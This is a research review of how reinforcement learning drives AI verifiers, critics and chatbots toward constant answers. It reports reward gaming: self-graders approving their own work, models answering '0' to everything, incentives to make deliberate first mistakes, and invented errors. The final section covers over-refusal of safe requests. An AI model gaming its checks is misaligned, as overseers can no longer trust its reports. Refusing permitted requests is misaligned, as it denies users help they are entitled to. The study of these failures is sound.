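The labels in these experiments were much less imbalanced than they would be for real rare events. For each share of the rarer label, the table gives the likelihood ratio that evidence must reach before the rarer verdict improves an accuracy reward. It also gives the number of rarer cases in a batch of 1,024, the size that both *StepWiser* and Mirror-Verifier used.

| Share of the rarer label | Experiment | Minimum likelihood ratio | Rarer cases per batch |
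|---|---|---|---|
| 43.5% | *StepWiser*, ratio rule, 1.5B model | 1.3 | 445 |
| 25% | Yang and colleagues | 3 | 256 |
| 15% | Deng and colleagues | 5.7 | 154 |
| 1% | None | 99 | 10 |

A judge of modest ability can reach a likelihood ratio of 1.3 or 3. *StepWiser*'s balanced 7B judge, trained with the ratio rule, located the error in 66.5% of flawed school-mathematics solutions and raised a false alarm on 20% of sound ones, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. The true ratio for flagging a solution is somewhat higher, because ProcessBench also requires the judge to identify the right step. At the splits tested in mathematics, such a judge would earn more reward by judging than by giving a constant answer, so a collapse to a constant answer there would suggest a problem in learning.

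At a base rate of 1%, an accuracy reward would favour never flagging the event for the same judge, even if the training algorithm worked perfectly. The experiments also suggest that algorithms can settle on a constant answer when the reward favours it much less strongly. Both are good reasons to expect collapse at 1% unless the judge's evidence is nearly conclusive. This expectation rests mostly on the arithmetic, because none of the experiments here used a base rate near 1%.

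The experiments provide less evidence about how quickly a collapse would happen or how a much stronger model would behave. The largest judge trained with reinforcement learning had 35 billion parameters, and a frontier model might start with evidence strong enough to clear a ratio of 99 in many cases. Most of the results also come from mathematics, and none of the four projects reports repeating its unbalanced runs with different random seeds, although *StepWiser* got consistent results with its three labelling rules. Published accounts probably overstate how often imbalance causes trouble, because researchers who train successfully on uneven labels have little reason to mention them.

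The remedies may also not carry over to rare events. Equalizing the labels removed about half of Mirror-Verifier's data. At a base rate of 1%, it would remove 98%, leaving 2,000 of 100,000 cases.

A balanced judge may not be better when errors are that rare. *StepWiser*'s unbalanced judge located 42.5% of the errors in the school-mathematics solutions but raised false alarms on only 4.5% of the sound ones. If 100 of 10,000 solutions were flawed, the balanced judge would locate 24 more errors and raise about 1,530 more false alarms. It would be the better choice only if locating one more error were worth about 64 false alarms.

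## Error-finding when "nothing wrong" is the easier answer

A verifier that gives only a verdict earns the same reward for recognizing a flawed solution as for recognizing a sound one. A critic usually also has to say where the error is. If a text has no errors, the right answer is an empty list, which takes no skill to write. On a flawed text, the critic may earn the full reward only if it finds every error and marks it exactly. A critic that always returns an empty list can therefore earn more than one that always reports an error, even when half the texts contain errors.

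Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, where they trained models to find hallucinations, which here means claims in a generated text that its source does not support. Their method, RL4HS, applies GRPO to RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers to questions, and short articles written from structured data (the "data-to-text" task). People have marked the unsupported passages, or spans, in each text. The critic writes out its reasoning and then lists the passages it considers unsupported.

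### What a partly right answer earns

The reward is 1 if the text has no marked spans and the critic lists none. Otherwise it is the span-F1, which compares the two sets of characters:

span-F1 = 2 × characters in both ÷ (characters flagged + characters marked)

In one example, an article about a restaurant mentions "catering services" that do not appear in the restaurant's data. The marked span has 17 characters, and a critic that lists exactly those words earns 1. A critic that lists the whole 86-character sentence has also found the error but earns 34 ÷ 103, or 0.33. An empty list and a flag on a different sentence both earn 0.

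The earlier threshold formula shows how this affects the decision to flag. Let s be the average span-F1 that a critic earns when it flags a text that really is flawed. A hit then pays s, a correct silence pays 1, and a miss or a false alarm pays nothing, so flagging is worthwhile only if the probability of an error exceeds

t = 1 ÷ (1 + s)

Let s be the average reward a critic gets for flagging a flawed text. If the critic always marks errors exactly, s is 1, and flagging earns more than staying silent when the text is more than 50% likely to be flawed, the same threshold as under an accuracy reward. If s is 0.33, the threshold rises to 75%. When half the texts are flawed, a critic that never flags anything earns 0.5 on average, while one that flags something in every text earns only s/2.

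GRPO standardizes rewards within each group of answers, but this does not remove the bias. Suppose a critic gives eight answers on a clean text and eight on a flawed one, and four in each group are empty lists.

| | Four empty lists | Four lists with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text, rewards | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Clean text, advantages | +1 each | −1 each |
| Flawed text, rewards | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.9 |
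| Flawed text, advantages | −0.5 each | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +2.5 |

Averaged over the two texts, the empty lists have an advantage of +0.25 and the flags have −0.25. On the clean text, every empty list scores higher than every flag. On the flawed text, two of the flags miss the error and score no higher than an empty list, so the empty lists lose less there than they gain on the clean text.

Su and colleagues measured the same bias in an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. "No hallucination" answers had a higher average advantage than flags on all three tasks. The data-to-text result is the most informative because 69% of that task's training texts contain a hallucination, so if label frequency were the cause, flags should have had the advantage. The team also gave flawed texts extra weight in training so that the two classes counted equally, but the critic still shifted towards answering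 "no hallucination". Its recall gradually fell during GRPO training, while its precision stayed fairly high.

The drift did not end in collapse. The GRPO-trained model's recall was 47.3%, almost the same as the 47.0% that ordinary supervised training gave, and far above the untrained model's 12.3%. (Recall and precision in these results are shares of characters, averaged over the three tasks.)

### Scaling the advantage instead of the reward

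Lowering the reward for a correct empty list would still leave the advantages on the clean text at +1 and −1, because GRPO's standardization would cancel the change.

Su and colleagues therefore make the adjustment after standardization, as *RL Tango* did with its class weights. Their method, Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), multiplies every advantage on a clean text by a factor α, which they set to 0.5 after testing the trained models on validation data. In the example above, the advantages on the clean text become +0.5 and −0.5, so the average for each kind of answer is zero.

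They also tried removing the division by the standard deviation, so that a smaller reward for silence would take effect. The table gives the results for the 7B model.

| Training | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| CAPO, α = 0.5 | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| No division, correct silence pays 1 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
| No division, correct silence pays 0.5 | 62.2 | 49.4 | 54.7 |
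| No division, correct silence pays 0.1 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

The paper concludes that rescaling the reward cannot solve the problem and that standardization is crucial, but its results support a weaker conclusion. Without division by the standard deviation, each reduction in the reward for reporting no errors raised recall, as the threshold formula predicts, and the middle setting scored slightly higher than GRPO. CAPO scored higher still, but by only 1.2 points.

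CAPO's gain over GRPO also came mostly from one task. On data-to-text, recall rose by 6.1 points and span-F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4. On question answering, span-F1 rose by 1.4 points, less than the standard deviation of either method's results, and on summaries it fell slightly. If CAPO were correcting for rare errors, it should have helped least on data-to-text, where most outputs contain errors.

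Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *SOPO* with a newer 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it with GRPO, CAPO and their own method, starting from the same checkpoint each time. Precision and recall come from one run through the test set, and the last column is an average over ten runs.

| Training | Precision | Recall | Span-F1, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.4 | 55.1 | 59.49 |
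| CAPO | 62.2 | 58.7 | 59.75 |
| SOPO | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.34 |

CAPO again made the critic flag errors more often, but lower precision cancelled nearly all of the benefit. The ten runs repeated only the test, not the training, so a difference of 0.26 could easily change sign if the models were retrained. CAPO had a clearer advantage over GRPO on two datasets outside RAGTruth where only the verdict is scored. Its balanced accuracy was 75.3% on one, compared with 72.6% for GRPO, and its accuracy was 69.2% on the other, compared with 67.5%.

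Dong and colleagues also object to CAPO's scaling of advantages, but their objection does not apply to CAPO as Su and colleagues describe it. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, and Dong and colleagues argue that scaling the advantages afterwards can destroy this balance and make training unstable. Their argument is sound when the factor differs between answers in the same group, as it would with a penalty for long answers. CAPO multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same number, because all the answers concern the same text, so the sum stays at zero. The unstable run they report applied their own penalty after standardization, so it is not evidence against CAPO.

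SOPO instead addresses hard texts, where all of a critic's flags may miss and leave the group without a training signal. During training, a larger model that is given the marked spans reads the critic's reasoning, points out the first faulty step and asks a leading question without revealing the answer. The critic can then try again, for up to six turns in total, but each extra turn reduces its reward. With these hints, 48% of the sampled attempts were usable for updates, compared with 41% under GRPO. The trained critic works without hints, and its recall and precision were both higher than under GRPO. SOPO seems to have made the critic better at finding errors, whereas CAPO mainly changes how readily a critic flags. The hints increased training computation by about 19%, but a SOPO checkpoint that used about as much computation as GRPO still averaged 62.96.

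### How models lean before this training

Language models already differ greatly in how readily they report errors. Su and colleagues gave several models the RAGTruth task with instructions alone:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 9.0 | 53.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.0 | 36.2 | 33.7 |
| o3 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 30.0 | 42.2 |

QwQ-32B missed nine tenths of the unsupported text. GPT-5 found most of it, but for every character it flagged correctly, it also flagged more than two characters of acceptable text. The same reward could therefore have quite different effects depending on the starting model, because QwQ-32B would produce far fewer flags for training to reinforce than GPT-5 would.

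The low precision does not prove that GPT-5 invented errors. A critic that quoted the whole sentence about the restaurant would have a precision of 20% despite being right about the catering. The unit of measurement can even reverse a model's apparent leaning. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B on the same collection but counted whole responses, so any flag in a flawed response was a hit. By that count, Qwen3-14B caught 90.0% of the flawed responses, with a precision of 54.7%. The two teams may have worded their instructions differently, but part of the gap must come from flags that were too short or in the wrong place.

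The same tests show that reasoning can make a model flag fewer responses as flawed. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering instead of answering directly, the share of flawed responses it caught fell from 90.9% to 83.1%, and its precision rose from 53.6% to 68.3%.

When checking difficult mathematics, weaker models strongly tend to find nothing wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours judging the 1,860 steps and found 58% of them correct. A step counted as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or used a result without adequate support.

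The benchmark measures the share of correct steps that a verifier passes and the share of wrong steps that it catches, and reports the plain average and harmonic mean of the two rates. The rates can be calculated from these two averages. GPT-4.1 passed about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy was therefore about 63%, just five points higher than a judge that called every step correct would score. Llama 3.3 70B caught about 10% of the wrong steps. GPT-5 did much better, with one rate at about 94% and the other at about 79%.

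The likelier explanation for this strong leaning is that a model looks for a flaw, fails to find one and marks the step correct. Class imbalance is a less likely cause because none of these results came from training on the benchmark's labels, and a 58% majority is too small to have such an effect. Failure to find flaws would also explain why verifiers do worse on harder material. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*.

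A solution's familiarity may also affect the verdict. *Ask-Before-Detection* (2024) found that language models were less accurate at finding errors in solutions to school word problems when the solutions used unconventional methods. The score combined sound and flawed solutions, so it does not show whether the models rejected valid unconventional solutions or missed errors in flawed ones.

A model's tendency to favor one answer also depends on how the question is asked. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) altered chains of reasoning in several ways, including leaving out a necessary step, and used three different prompts to ask models to find the flaw.

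| Prompt | Omissions found | False alarms on unaltered chains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 20% | 11 points |
| Lists the types of error | 79% | 20% | 59 points |
| Asks specifically about omissions | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

Naming the types of error helped the models find far more omissions with no more false alarms. Asking only about omissions mostly made them more inclined to report errors, whether or not there were any. The wording had little effect on how well they found contradictions and invented facts, which a critic can quote from the text. A reward like span-F1 would have trouble crediting a critic for finding an omission, because there is no faulty passage to quote.

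Finding errors in whole scientific papers is harder still. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from 83 papers with 91 known errors. A reported error counts as a hit only if its location matches that of a known error and a language model confirms that the two descriptions refer to the same problem. Any other report lowers precision, even if it identifies a real error that nobody had recorded.

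Models have improved quickly on part of this test. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with faulty equations or proofs, which contain 29 errors. The best result from the original study was 21.1%, and a single call to a newer model finds more than half. But every paper in this set is flawed, so the result doesn't measure how often the model would report an error in a sound one.

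### Invented errors

A critic can also fail in the opposite way, by describing an error that does not exist. A reward based only on the verdict does not always discourage this. A critic that rejects a flawed proof for an imaginary reason gets the same reward as one that finds the real gap. The first critic's verdict is correct, but its critique would mislead anyone who used it to repair the proof.

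*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to write proofs and verify them. It used "meta-verification" to check the verifier's critiques as well as its verdicts, and reports that this largely reduced the number of invented issues. Critique quality mattered especially because the project also trained the proof writer to find and fix issues in its own work before giving a final answer.

However, checking critiques can bring back the bias towards reporting no error. Suppose a verifier earns 1 for accepting a sound proof, but earns 1 for rejecting a flawed one only if a checker also confirms the stated reason. Rejecting a sound proof already earned nothing, so the new condition lowers only the reward for correct rejections. If the checker confirms 60% of them, s is 0.6 in the earlier formula, and rejecting has the higher expected reward only when the probability of an error exceeds 62.5%. The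 threshold falls back towards 50% as the critiques improve, provided the verifier keeps rejecting proofs often enough to learn. A designer could also scale the advantages, as CAPO does, or require a checkable justification for accepting a proof.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by not letting the critic answer "nothing wrong". One model writes a short biography or a program, and the critic must name one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false claim or a test that the program would fail. An outside validator checks that point, using Wikipedia for biographies and test cases for programs. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the validator confirms the error, and otherwise the writer gets 1. Training compares several criticisms of the same output and makes the confirmed ones more likely. If none is confirmed, perhaps because the output has no errors, there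 is no confirmed criticism to compare with the others.

The critic therefore never gets a reward for inventing an error or for honestly answering "nothing wrong". It learns which claim is most likely to be false without having to decide whether any claim is doubtful enough to report, so the base rate does not push it towards always giving the same verdict.

Early in training, the critic often proposed trivial or imaginary mistakes, and the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies fell from 65.3% to 64.1% before later rising to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC.

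The project also tested training without a reliable validator or a learning critic, using a smaller writer that started with 61.9% of its facts correct. When random labels replaced the validator's results, that share fell to 60.7%. When the critic was not trained, it rose to 82.5%, slightly higher than the 81.7% with a trained critic. But this was partly because the writer wrote less, producing 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6.

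Late in training, about 60% of the facts the trained critic challenged in biographies were true, compared with about 81% for the untrained critic. About 18% of the facts in the finished biographies were false with either critic, so the trained critic was right about twice as often as random picks would have been, and the untrained critic was right only slightly more often than chance. In programming, the share of the untrained critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the writer adapted to it, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

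These false criticisms matter less when a computer can check them. It can run a proposed test in moments and discard it if the program passes. A critic of scientific papers may have no such validator, and an author would then have to investigate every invented error by hand.

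## Models that produce their own cases or labels

In the experiments so far, an answer key, a set of tests or human annotators ultimately decided whether a verdict was right. Some models in training also produce the cases they judge, or the labels that determine their reward, which gives them new ways to earn a high reward with a constant answer. A model that writes the solutions it later judges can change the base rate. If nearly all its solutions are wrong, it can earn nearly the full reward for judging by always answering "wrong". A model trained with GC-RL, a method covered later, did write wrong answers and then mark them wrong. A model that supplies the labels can instead loosen its standard until its own work passes.

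### Writing and grading with the same model

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) reports this loosening in Command R7B, a small Cohere model that the team trained to follow instructions. A prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Another model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and a verifier answered each question about the response. In the simplest version, the reward was the share of "yes" answers, so a response that met two of three requirements earned 2/3. The team measured real progress with IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check.

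With a separate 20-billion-parameter verifier, IFEval accuracy rose from 73.9% to 84.2% in 500 training steps. When the model being trained was also the verifier, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while the measured reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier drifts towards approving every item, even when a requirement is unmet.

They give two causes. First, the writer and verifier have the same blind spots, so the model is most likely to approve the mistakes it is most likely to make. Second, laxer grading can raise the reward as much as better writing does. Suppose a model's responses meet 70% of their requirements, and its verifier approves 90% of the met requirements and 30% of the unmet ones. The average reward is 0.72. Writing that meets 80% of the requirements raises it to 0.78, but so does a verifier that approves 50% of the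 unmet requirements. If the verifier approves everything, the reward is 1 however bad the responses are.

GRPO treats the verifier's reward for a response as a fixed number, so training the writer does not directly favour a more lenient verifier. But the collapsed run trained both roles on the verifier's own signal, with shared parameters. Complete collapse cannot explain the whole 19-point fall, because a verifier that approves every response gives the writer no training signal. Much of the damage probably came earlier, while the verifier still scored some responses above others for bad reasons, or from side effects of changing the shared parameters.

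Changes in the verifier during training seem to have done more harm than the errors it shared with the writer. When Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the untrained model as the verifier, accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. The frozen copy's judgements were too poor to improve the writer, but they did not make it worse. However, that run was only half as long as the one that collapsed.

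To stabilize training, the team took several votes on each checklist item and added three things to the training:

- **Labelled examples.** The verifier also trains on responses for which the right verdict on each item is known.
- **Replayed examples.** The verifier trains on the model's recent responses, with the label "yes" if at least 75% of its votes approved an item and "no" if at most 37.5% did.
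- **An anti-collapse penalty.** If a response fails any item by the verifier's own count, training reduces "yes" votes on all its items that received at least one.

| Training, 100 steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 3 votes | 76.27% |
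| Labelled and replayed examples, 8 votes | 77.02% |

Each change adds less than a point, or about four or five prompts, so their order of importance is uncertain. All the stabilized runs also stopped after 100 steps, whereas the collapse took up to 400, so they do not show that the remedy lasts. The penalty has no effect once the verifier approves everything, because no response then fails its checklist. Only the labelled examples add information from outside the model, and a separate verifier still did much better, reaching 82.4% after 200 steps.

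### Self-correction that changes nothing

A model asked to revise its own answers is also judging them, even if it never outputs a verdict. If it always repeats its first answer, it is in effect never flagging an error.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, described this collapse in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model solved a mathematics problem, received a message that its solution might contain an error, and tried again. An answer key supplied the rewards during training, but in tests the model had to decide for itself whether to change its solution. The last two columns show the share of all problems on which the second attempt corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

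| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Supervised, on corrections and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe, their method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

When the untrained model revised its answers, it changed more than three times as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right. It would have scored 11.2 points higher on the second attempt by repeating its first answers, which is what the supervised model in the second row learned to do.

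Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result. The model's first and second attempts both improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon rarely changed its answer. Kumar and colleagues explain that a model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to correct its mistakes or by learning to get the first answer right and then leave it alone. Only learning to correct mistakes helps when the model gets a new problem wrong.

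SCoRe trains in two stages. In stage one, only the second attempt earns reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the untrained model would write, so there are still mistakes to correct. In stage two, both attempts earn reward, and the second attempt also gets a bonus of α × (second reward − first reward). *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which re-implements the method, sets α to 10.

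For a given first attempt, this bonus does not change which revisions raise the expected reward, because it multiplies both the gain from correcting a wrong answer and the loss from spoiling a right one by 1 + α. It could, however, encourage a model to make errors that it then corrects. With α at 10, two right answers receive a total reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one receives 11. If training credits the first attempt with that total, a model that can answer correctly gets more reward by answering wrongly first. There is no sign that this happened in SCoRe, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

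With SCoRe, the change in accuracy between attempts improved by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4, and 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Removing the first training stage cut the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6.

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) found that the first stage can also fail, because its penalty on changing the first attempt drove small models' reward to zero. The paper suggests that these models were too poor at correcting errors to start learning. A model that had first learned from examples of correction did not collapse, which supports this explanation.

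### Verdicts that lead to another attempt

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had a model solve a problem, state whether its solution was correct, and try again only if it had judged the solution wrong. They used an answer key to reward both the solutions and the verdicts. The model quickly stopped changing its answers when it had to revise every time, but kept changing them when it revised only after judging an answer wrong. Part of this difference may come from how it was measured, since a model that has just judged its answer wrong has little reason to repeat it.

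PAG improved accuracy only slightly. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 65.2% with PAG, 63.9% with the team's version of SCoRe, and 64.0% with ordinary two-attempt training, even though the ordinary training collapsed. PAG had a larger effect on the model's verdicts. After training, the model flagged 65.8% of its wrong answers and 8.8% of its right ones.

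This arrangement can still push a judge towards a constant verdict, even though its labels are accurate. A verdict of "wrong" leads to another attempt, which can earn its own reward. Suppose a second attempt preserves a right answer 95% of the time and repairs a wrong one 10% of the time. If the verdict gets credit for what follows, and there is no bonus, the payoffs are:

| | Solution wrong | Solution right |
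|---|---|---|
| Verdict "wrong" | 1 + 0.10 = 1.10 | 0 + 0.95 = 0.95 |
| Verdict "right" | 0 | 1 |

A false alarm lowers the reward by only 0.05, so by the earlier threshold formula, the model should call a solution wrong whenever it estimates more than about a 4% chance of an error (0.05 ÷ 1.15). When Jiang and colleagues let later rewards count towards earlier turns, the verifier ended up calling every solution wrong. Their remedy is to credit each turn only with its own reward, which restores the threshold to 50% and removes any incentive to make a deliberate mistake on the first attempt.

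### Agreement as a reward

Developers who have no answer key can use a model's own answers to produce labels. In the usual procedure, described in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), they sample several answers to each problem, treat the most common one as the label, and give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it. In *CoVerRL*'s tests, a majority-vote method called TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 50.1% to 73.8%.

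Training on majority-vote labels works partly because a wrong label can still produce right rewards. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and, of ten sampled answers, three are 15, one is 12 and the other six are all different. The label is then 15, which is wrong, but the other six answers are also wrong and correctly earn nothing. As training makes the answers more alike, a wrong label produces fewer right rewards, and if all ten answers are 15, every reward is wrong. In *CoVerRL*'s TTRL run, the share of right rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of right labels stayed near 70%. When a judge has only two possible verdicts, a wrong label makes every reward on that case wrong, because the wrong verdicts are rewarded and the right ones earn nothing.

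*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. The model can also learn to give the same answer to every problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions ended its solutions to two different problems with the answer 0, although its reasoning contained the right answers, 68.4 grams and a formula for a wheel's top speed. All the sampled answers were 0, so each earned full reward.

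Other projects have reported similar failures, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites several in its discussion of when such rewards can replace verification. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that accuracy under majority voting fell sharply in three models, but stayed stable when training also used rephrased questions. A model that always answers 0 would give the same answer to rephrased questions too, so rephrasing probably makes the constant answer harder to reach without reducing its reward.

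Research on peer prediction, which studies how to pay people for judgements that nobody can check, had already identified this weakness. The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two people when their reports match. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) gives the example of workers asked to look for objectionable images, who could declare every image clean without looking. Two honest workers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of images, while two who always answer "clean" agree on all of them.

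If everyone else answers "clean", nobody gains by answering differently, so the constant answer is an equilibrium. Researchers call it uninformative because the reports don't depend on the images. More elaborate schemes have the same problem. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that honesty typically isn't the equilibrium with the highest payments, but shows how to modify the payments so that it usually is.

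Dasgupta and Ghosh's solution is to subtract the agreement that would occur by chance:

payment = agreement on this case − agreement expected from the two workers' reports on other cases

Workers who always answer "clean" get 1 − 1, or 0, and random guessing also averages 0. If both workers are honest and right with probability p, each earns on average

2 × (2p − 1)² × π(1 − π)

(The published formula omits the factor of 2, which does not affect the argument.) With p at 90%, the formula gives 0.32 when half the images are objectionable but only 0.013 when 1% are. Honest work still pays more than a constant answer, but the advantage nearly disappears for rare events, as it did with the Brier score. Dasgupta and Ghosh can scale up the payments to cover the workers' effort if they know a minimum frequency for the rarer answer.

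*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that output agreement, which rewards raters for matching each other's reports, can lead honest raters to give the same answer whatever they see. In the paper's example, each rater sees a noisy score for an essay and should report "high" if it exceeds 0.1, slightly above the average score of 0. A rater who sees 0.11 expects the other rater's score to be closer to average, and so sees only a 48% chance that the other will also report "high". Such raters switch to "low", which in effect raises the cut-off. Raters just above the new cut-off then have the same reason to switch, and this continues until everyone always reports "low".

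The pressure is much stronger for rare events. If only 5% of scores exceed the cut-off, a borderline rater under the same model has a 17% chance of a matching "high". A rater who wants to agree with the others should then report "high" for only about one essay in 2,000. Subtracting chance agreement can make the constant answers unstable, but in many cases it leaves only one workable cut-off, which the data, not the designer, determine.

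This correction would also remove the reward for a language model that always gives the same answer, but not the reward for shared mistakes. Peer prediction usually assumes that raters do not coordinate, while answers sampled from one model come from the same parameters and often contain the same errors. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) mentions the related limitation that raters may do better by coordinating on some unintended feature than by being honest. For example, samples from one model could agree well beyond chance by flagging every long solution.

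### Checking the majority's answer

*CoVerRL* adds a verifier to majority voting and uses the same model to write and verify solutions. It labels solutions that reach the majority answer "correct" and a solution that reaches the least common answer "incorrect". The verifier gives equal numbers of verdicts on the two classes. The method trains on a problem only if most verdicts on the majority answer are favourable.

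The project compared this with a baseline that used PAG's method but took its labels from majority votes. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the baseline verifier came to reject almost all answers, both correct and wrong. Each rejection led to a revision, and accuracy after revision dropped from about 45% to nearly zero. First-attempt accuracy then collapsed too.

*CoVerRL* attributes its stability to balanced labels, but the stable version also used GRPO instead of PPO and filtered its problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing. PPO is unlikely to be the only cause of the collapse, since Jiang and colleagues used it with an answer key and their verifier did not collapse. *CoVerRL* also attributes the collapse partly to a difference in variety. Solutions that reach the majority answer resemble one another, while wrong ones differ in many ways, and the verifier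 overfits to the wrong ones.

An appendix gives a reason to think the change of algorithm mattered. GRPO's standardization weights each kind of solution by √[p(1 − p)], where p is the chance that the verifier approves it. If the verifier approves 95% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, the wrong ones get about 2.2 times the weight. Training therefore concentrates on the solutions the verifier judges less accurately, and balanced labels alone would not produce that weighting.

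On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training raised the share of wrong majority answers that the verifier filtered out from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded only about 5% of right ones. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging its own solutions rose from 54.0% to 86.5% on MATH500 and from 12.9% to 58.8% on AIME 2024, a harder competition. But the trained model solved only 14.6% of the AIME problems at the first attempt, so always answering "wrong" would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the trained model's 58.8%.

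*CoVerRL* also tested a verifier that did not reason at length before its verdict. Within 100 training steps, its responses shrank from over 500 tokens to stock phrases such as "The answer is correct". It was much less accurate than the version that reasoned. The verifier could still choose between "correct" and "wrong", so using stock phrases does not necessarily mean giving the same verdict every time. But a reward for the verdict alone does little to preserve written checks that do not make the verdicts more accurate.

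## Refusing and abstaining

A chatbot that refuses a request is in effect flagging it as harmful. Its two constant policies are to refuse everything, which is safe but useless, and to comply with everything, which helps with safe requests but also with dangerous ones. Refusing a safe request, called over-refusal, is a false alarm, and complying with a harmful request is a miss.

The mix of cases determines which constant policy scores better. Most ordinary traffic is harmless, which favours always complying. But developers collect harmful prompts for safety training, and if 80% of the training prompts are harmful, always refusing is right 80% of the time. A model that learned to always refuse would be wrong on nearly all ordinary requests.

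A model has a similar choice with factual questions, because it can abstain by answering "I don't know". It can always abstain and never be wrong, or always answer and guess when it is unsure.

### How refusal wording earns reward

Developers often teach refusal through a reward model. In the usual method, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench* (2024), training fits the reward model's scores to people's choices between pairs of responses by this rule:

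chance that people prefer A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ [e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)]

Refusal wording can earn a high score from a reward model even if most of the prompts are harmless. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, 1,000 of them on harmful prompts. Half of those 1,000 compare a refusal with a compliant answer, and people always prefer the refusal. The model that wrote the responses hardly ever refused harmless prompts, so only 1% of the other 9,000 comparisons, or 90, include a refusal, and people always prefer the answer. Refusals therefore win 500 of the 590 comparisons between a refusal and an answer. A reward model that scored only the wording, regardless of the prompt, would score refusals log(500 ÷ 90), or about 1.7 points, higher than answers.

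Harmful prompts make up 10% of the whole data set but 85% of the comparisons that include a refusal, and the 85% is what matters here. A reward model that uses the prompt can do better than one that ignores it, but it has only 90 examples from which to learn that a refusal can be the worse response.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a small lead into a habit. Developers usually subtract a penalty, of strength β, when the model drifts from its starting point. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a refusal by

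e^(refusal's lead in score ÷ β)

Suppose the helpful content of an answer to some harmless request adds 1.2 points to its score, so that refusing still scores 0.5 points higher. If β is 0.1, the odds of refusing rise 148-fold, and a model that used to refuse this request 1% of the time now refuses it 60% of the time.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's previous assistant often refused controversial questions and that, after an objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to crowdworkers, who rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts when they compared the assistant's responses.

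Real reward models and chatbots do take the prompt into account, but sometimes only superficially. *XSTest* (2023), a test of "exaggerated safety", found that several leading models refused safe requests that resembled unsafe ones. It attributes this to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to certain words. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that the question was not meaningful, while another version explained it.

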